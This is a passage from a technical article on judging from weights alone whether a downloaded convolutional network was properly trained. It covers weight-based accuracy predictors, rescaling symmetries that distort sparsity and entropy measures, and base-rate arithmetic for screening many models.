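With all the data, the layer statistics ordered about 92% of pairs correctly and the graph predictors about 95%. With only a tenth of the data, the hierarchical version did slightly better than the layer statistics did with all of it.

Part of the task was to tell early checkpoints from late ones, since accuracy normally rises during training. This is useful for detecting a network whose training stopped too soon, but mixing early and late checkpoints makes the ranking easier than ranking only finished networks. Testing the predictors on the epoch-50 checkpoints alone would show how well they rank networks that completed training.

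*SANE* cuts the weights into pieces and compresses them with an autoencoder. It reached a τ of only 0.633 on the same ResNet-18s. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to training it on about a fifth as much data as the original SANE study used. The variety of networks in the training data may also matter, which *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) examines by training SANE on mixtures of network designs, image sets and training settings. Schürholt and colleagues applied simple statistics to their own ResNet-18s and concluded that precise predictions would need more advanced methods.

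The layer statistics also worked well for detecting backdoors. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18s for each of three attacks, using the same settings and seeds as 200 clean ones. A predictor fitted to the statistics identified 78%, 98% and 89% of the backdoored test networks across the three attacks. An ordinary graph predictor failed on two of the attacks, while one hierarchical version was almost perfect on all three. But the predictors had learned from examples of the same attacks on the same network design. The researchers warn that a clean result does not guarantee that a network is safe.

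### Predicting for unseen designs

A general check would have to work on network designs that were not used to fit the predictor. The best recent tests of this use vision transformers, so their results don't apply directly to 3×3 filters, but they show how much transfer is possible.

*Interfaces and Modules* introduces a collection of 1,200 transformers trained on CIFAR-100, with 12 versions of each of 100 designs. The versions differ in learning rate and in the share of the training images they used. The predictor had to rank the 12 versions of an unseen design by their loss, which is close to identifying the networks that had too little training data.

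| Designs tested | Best earlier predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unseen designs of familiar size | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Eight larger unseen designs | 0.58 | 0.75 |

A τ of 0.75 means the predictor put about 88% of pairs in the right order, even though the designs were larger than any used to fit it. Because all comparisons were between versions of one design, the predictor couldn't score well just by ranking better designs higher. However, each figure comes from fitting the predictor once, and the collection covers one family of transformers and one image set.

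Ranking unseen designs by accuracy is easier than estimating their accuracy. In a similar test by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, predictions from layer statistics had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.795 but an R² of only 0.554. Their hierarchical predictor reached a τ of 0.863 and an R² of 0.962.

The image set can also change which design is best. Ockerman, Wu and Stewart (2022) trained four convolutional designs on eight image sets in *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling*. The designs ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small part of ImageNet, but differently on all four sets of farm images. The test covered only four designs, but its results give reason to doubt that a predictor fitted to CIFAR networks could choose a good classifier for crop diseases. *WeightCLIP* (2026) tries to supply some of the missing context by using information about the image set to shape how it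 represents a network's weights.

### What a predictor for downloaded networks would require

Fitting a predictor takes far more data and computing than testing a single network, because it requires training hundreds of networks of a suitable design and measuring their accuracy on labelled images. A user who could do this for the right task could test the downloaded network on the same images instead. A predictor therefore helps only if someone else has already fitted and published one for similar networks.

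For detecting undertraining, it might be more useful to predict the accuracy a network would reach if its training continued. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the future or final accuracy of a network still in training from its current weights and, optionally, earlier checkpoints. If such predictions were also accurate for downloaded networks, a predicted final accuracy well above the estimated current accuracy would suggest that training had stopped too soon.

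One could also use a predictor to test whether sparsity (S) and variance entropy (H) are related to accuracy. The Small CNN Zoo is public, and its networks have 256 filters in each of their second and third layers, enough for a usable H. The test would leave out networks with near-chance accuracy, add S and H to the 56 statistics, and check whether the predictions improve. The ResNet-18s would be a harder test, because they have batch normalization and much deeper layers.

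## Testing a verdict before acting on it

A weight-only check can give opposite verdicts on two networks that produce the same output for every image, because some weight changes cancel out inside the network but still alter sparsity (S), variance entropy (H) or orthogonality. A user should therefore rule out these and other harmless explanations before rejecting a model.

### One enlarged filterbank

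Suppose a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels is followed by batch normalization, and its largest weight is 0.5. The one-hundredth rule counts a filter as near-zero if none of its weights exceeds 0.005. Multiplying the whole filterbank that contains the largest weight by 100 raises that weight to 50 and the threshold to 0.5. No weight in the other 63 filterbanks exceeds 0.5, so all their filters now count as near-zero, and S rises to at least 63/64, or about 0.98.

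Multiplying the filter weights by 100 hardly changes the network's output, because batch normalization cancels the factor. A finished network uses a stored mean and variance for each channel, so the test also requires multiplying the stored mean by 100 and the stored variance by 10,000. The small constant that PyTorch adds to the variance leaves a difference of about five parts per million if the variance was originally 1.

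The same edit can hide the fact that a layer is untrained. If the layer still had its random initial weights, its H would be 0.954, above the randomness threshold of 0.950 for 4,096 filters. After the edit, almost all the variation would come from the 64 filters in the enlarged filterbank, so H would fall to about 0.92, below the threshold.

Ordinary training is unlikely to make weights differ in size by a factor of 100, but smaller differences are normal. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) gives a simplified model of gradient descent in which the length of a filterbank settles at a value proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, so 16 times the weight decay halves the weights. The length also grows with the square root of the channel's learned scale γ, so two filterbanks in one layer whose scales differ by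 a factor of 25 would differ in length by a factor of 5. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the first-layer weights roughly followed the fourth-root rule wherever training had time to converge.

Training time matters too. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that, without weight decay, growing weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. In gradient descent, this rate is inversely proportional to the square of the weights' norm, so the norm had roughly tripled. Large weights may therefore reflect the training settings more than the quality of the result.

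### Rescaling across two layers

ReLU networks without batch normalization can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute. Because ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a channel's filterbank and bias by α is cancelled by dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of networks reachable this way a "scale orbit". According to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), this symmetry extends to networks with pooling and skip connections.

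*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this freedom to challenge the popular explanation that networks do well on new images because they are flat, meaning that the loss rises little when the weights change slightly. The paper showed that any such ReLU network has equivalents that are arbitrarily less flat. The same objection applies to measures that depend on the size of the weights.

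In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe a version for networks with batch normalization. It multiplies a channel's scale γ by α and divides the next layer's weights for that channel by α. They don't mention the shift β, but it must also be multiplied by α unless it is zero.

Rescaling a channel by α can make a working filterbank look dead. If α is 100, the next layer's filters for that channel become 100 times smaller, and all of them may count as near-zero. A full column of near-zero filters normally suggests that the channel feeding it is dead. Multiplying each column by its channel's γ removes the effect, because the product is the same for every α.

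Orthogonality can change just as much. Suppose the next layer has two filterbanks, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with one weight for each of two input channels. They are at right angles, so orthogonality is 1. If the first channel's scale and shift shrink tenfold and the next layer's weights for that channel grow tenfold, the filterbanks become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is then 99/101, or about 0.98, and orthogonality drops to 0.02.

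In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how rescaling affects pruning. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, removed some of its weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained them. When they randomly rescaled the trained network first, pruning the smallest weights, the usual method, removed different ones, and accuracy dropped sharply.

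The alternative method scores a weight by following every route through it from input to output, multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route, and adding up the products. A route with weights of 2 and 3 contributes 6. Rescaling by 10 changes those weights to 20 and 0.3, but their product is still 6, so the method chose the same weights before and after rescaling. Without rescaling, the two methods gave equal accuracy when removing 10% to 80% of the weights, so the new score was no better at finding unnecessary weights. Computing the score requires no images and takes 32 milliseconds for a ResNet-18.

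A downloaded file may never have gone through such a rescaling. Ye and colleagues observe that gradient training explores these equivalent versions very inefficiently, so networks trained in the same way probably have similar scales. But they also rescale γ and the next layer's weights on purpose, as a step in their pruning method. A file that has passed through a pruning or conversion tool is therefore more suspect than one straight from training.

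### What the remedies hide

One remedy is to fold batch normalization into the weights, which multiplies each filterbank by γ and divides it by the channel's stored standard deviation. In the first example this standard deviation is 100 times larger than before, so folding cancels the edit. But folding doesn't undo a change that shrinks γ and enlarges the next layer's weights to compensate. The channel still works normally, yet its folded filters may all count as near-zero. Any check for dead filterbanks that uses the shift and scale also has to come before folding.

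Another remedy is to divide each filterbank by its length, as the orthogonality score already does. This also cancels the factor of 100, but it makes genuinely weak filterbanks look as strong as the others. A filterbank would look normal even if its responses were too small for batch normalization to restore, or if its γ were zero.

Combining the two ideas removes both kinds of rescaling. The user multiplies each filter by the γ of the channel that feeds it, then divides every filterbank by its length. This works when only batch normalization and ReLU lie between two layers, as they do before the second convolution in each ResNet-18 block. It doesn't work across skip connections, where several layers share the same channels. The resulting values of S and H can't be compared with published ones.

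Researchers disagree about whether a measure must be invariant to rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a measure meant to track performance on new images. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) considers it desirable but not required, because rescaling is only one of many ways to change a large network's weights without changing its function. Invariance is not enough, since the number of layers is also invariant but doesn't indicate how well a network was trained. For a single downloaded network, it is simpler to repeat the check on a rescaled copy; if the verdict changes, it depended on scale.

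### Confirming the file and finding a fair comparison

The first check is to confirm that the weights loaded, which one can do by building the network twice with different random seeds and loading the file into each copy. Any layer that differs between the copies did not load and still has its random initial values. This takes seconds and needs no images.

The next step is to compare the network, layer by layer, with others of the same architecture. If the same layer is unusual in all of them, the architecture is a more likely cause than a failed training run.

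A user who has the training program and data can then retrain the network with another seed. If the new copy has the same odd layer, the cause lies in the design, the settings or the data. If it doesn't, something may have gone wrong in the original run. A few copies give only a rough idea of the normal range. The chance that another equally good network falls outside the range of n copies is 2/(n + 1), which is 33% for five copies and 10% for 19. Few people who download a model can retrain it, so this control is mainly useful to developers.

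### Known good and known bad models

The check should also be run on networks already known to be well or badly trained. Public networks with measured accuracy can serve as the good examples, and bad ones are easy to make by keeping the random initial weights, saving a network after one epoch, or training it on a tenth of the images. A network trained on random labels is also useful, because it will probably pass a check of the first layer. Whoever applies the check should not know which networks are which, especially if the verdict depends on looking at plots.

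A small test can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If a check passes all 20 good models in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit). Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 good models with no false alarms. These models should also differ from the ones used to set the threshold, or the measured rate will be too low.

### Removing the flagged filterbanks

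If suitable images are available, the most direct test is to remove the flagged filterbanks and see what changes. For a dead channel, setting the scale and shift to zero is enough. Removing a channel with a constant output also requires a correction in the next layer. For example, if the channel always outputs 0.5 and the weights of the next-layer filter applied to it sum to 0.4, the channel adds 0.2 to the response of the filterbank containing that filter. Ye and colleagues subtract this amount from the next normalization's stored mean, or add it to the bias if the next layer has no normalization.

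The correction is exact except at the image border, where a 3×3 filter also covers the added zeros. Border positions make up 12% of a 32×32 channel but 49% of a 7×7 channel, the typical size in the deepest layers of an ImageNet ResNet. Ye and colleagues therefore retrain the pruned network briefly. Someone who only wants to test a verdict can avoid the problem by leaving the channel in place and fixing its output at the constant.

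The user can count how many predictions change without labeling the images. If none of 300 predictions changes, the true share that would change is probably below 1%. The user does need labels to tell whether any changes make the network worse.

The result is easier to interpret if the user also removes the same number of unflagged filterbanks from that layer at random. If this does equally little harm, the layer has spare capacity, but the check hasn't picked out the filterbanks that matter least.

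Someone with images might instead rank channels by how much their outputs vary. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put that ranking in any order. Multiplying each channel's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling can't change.

### Innocent and worrying explanations

A suspicious measurement can pass all the rescaling tests and still have a cause other than poor training, such as the thresholding filters that adversarial training produces in first layers. But finding these filters doesn't prove that a network is robust. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, did not make it robust.

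| Observation | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer looks random | The weights failed to load | Nobody trained the network | Load the file twice with different seeds and compare the copies |
| One layer looks random | The network barely uses it, or later 1×1 layers make up for it | Training failed in that layer | Give the layer new random weights and count changed predictions |
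| S is very high in one layer | One large filterbank raised the threshold | Most filters contribute nothing | Divide each filterbank by its length and recompute S |
| S is very high in the first layer | Adversarial training produced thresholding filters | The layer has lost most of its detectors | Look for single-weight filters, then measure accuracy with and without an attack |
| A column of filters is near zero | The channel feeding it has a large scale | That channel is dead | Multiply the column by the channel's scale |
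| Many filterbanks are dead | The optimizer and penalty usually have this effect | The network lost channels it needed | Compare accuracy and dead filterbanks with networks trained the same way |
| H is close to 0 in a deep layer | The layer needs only one filter shape | The layer is much larger than necessary | Remove filterbanks and count changed predictions |
| One layer has much smaller weights than its neighbours | Batch normalization cancels the difference | Compression or fine-tuning damaged the layer | Fold normalization into the weights, then compare predictions with the original network |
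| Nothing looks unusual | Training went well | Training stopped early or used wrong labels | Measure accuracy on labelled images |

Martin and colleagues call it "scale collapse" when one or more layers change sharply in size while the rest hardly change. They found it in a compressed ResNet-20 and interpret it as possible damage. However, if batch normalization follows the layer, a change in size alone is not evidence of damage.

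The last row of the table matters most to anyone relying on a clean result. None of the table's tests of the weight file can separate that row's two explanations, so passing every check is weak evidence of good training.

### A hypothetical screen of 1,000 models

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when bad models are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of 1,000 models are undertrained, and that the check detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 18 undertrained models and 98 others.

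| Condition | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Properly trained | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, are undertrained. Deleting every flagged model would remove more than five good models for each undertrained one.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Detecting all 20 undertrained models would raise the share of flagged models that are undertrained from 16% to only 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. This share also depends on how common undertrained models are. If they made up 20% of all the models, as might happen in a folder of unfinished experiments, they would make up 69% of the flagged ones.

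Checking many layers makes a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve. For a network of 16 independent layers to have a false-alarm rate of 10%, each layer's rate would have to be about 0.7%.

A second weight-only check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would flag about 16 of the 18 undertrained models and 10 of the 98 good ones that the first check flagged, so 62% of the models flagged twice would be undertrained. But S and H come from the same weights, and one enlarged filterbank can distort both. If both checks made exactly the same mistakes, the share would stay at 16%.

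The screen is much more useful for deciding which models to test. Running 200 labelled images through each flagged model takes 23,200 predictions, compared with 200,000 for all 1,000 models. However, testing only the flagged models leaves the two undertrained models that the screen missed undetected.

### Measured error rates

The main studies of weight-only checks don't give the figures needed to fill in this table with real data. Martin and colleagues summarise their comparisons with R² and Kendall's τ, which describe how well a measure follows accuracy across a group of networks, but don't show what share of bad networks a fixed limit would catch or what share of good ones it would reject. Gavrikov and Keuper had no independent record of which degenerated layers were actually bad, so they could not count mistakes.

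Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report detection rates for backdoors, but they trained their predictors on the same attacks and network design that they tested them on. Those rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a check for undertraining would detect it in unfamiliar models.

The checkpoints that Schürholt and colleagues released could be used to measure directly how often the verdict is wrong. One would first define undertraining, for example as accuracy at least five percentage points below what the same network reached at the end of its run. One would then set a limit for H on some of the networks and count misses and false alarms on the rest, keeping all checkpoints from one run in the same group. Measuring a detection rate near 90% to within five points would take about 140 independent undertrained networks, and measuring a false-alarm rate near 1% to within one point would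 take about 380 good ones. The results should be reported separately for each stage of training, because a check that catches nearly every network stopped after one epoch might miss most of those stopped halfway.
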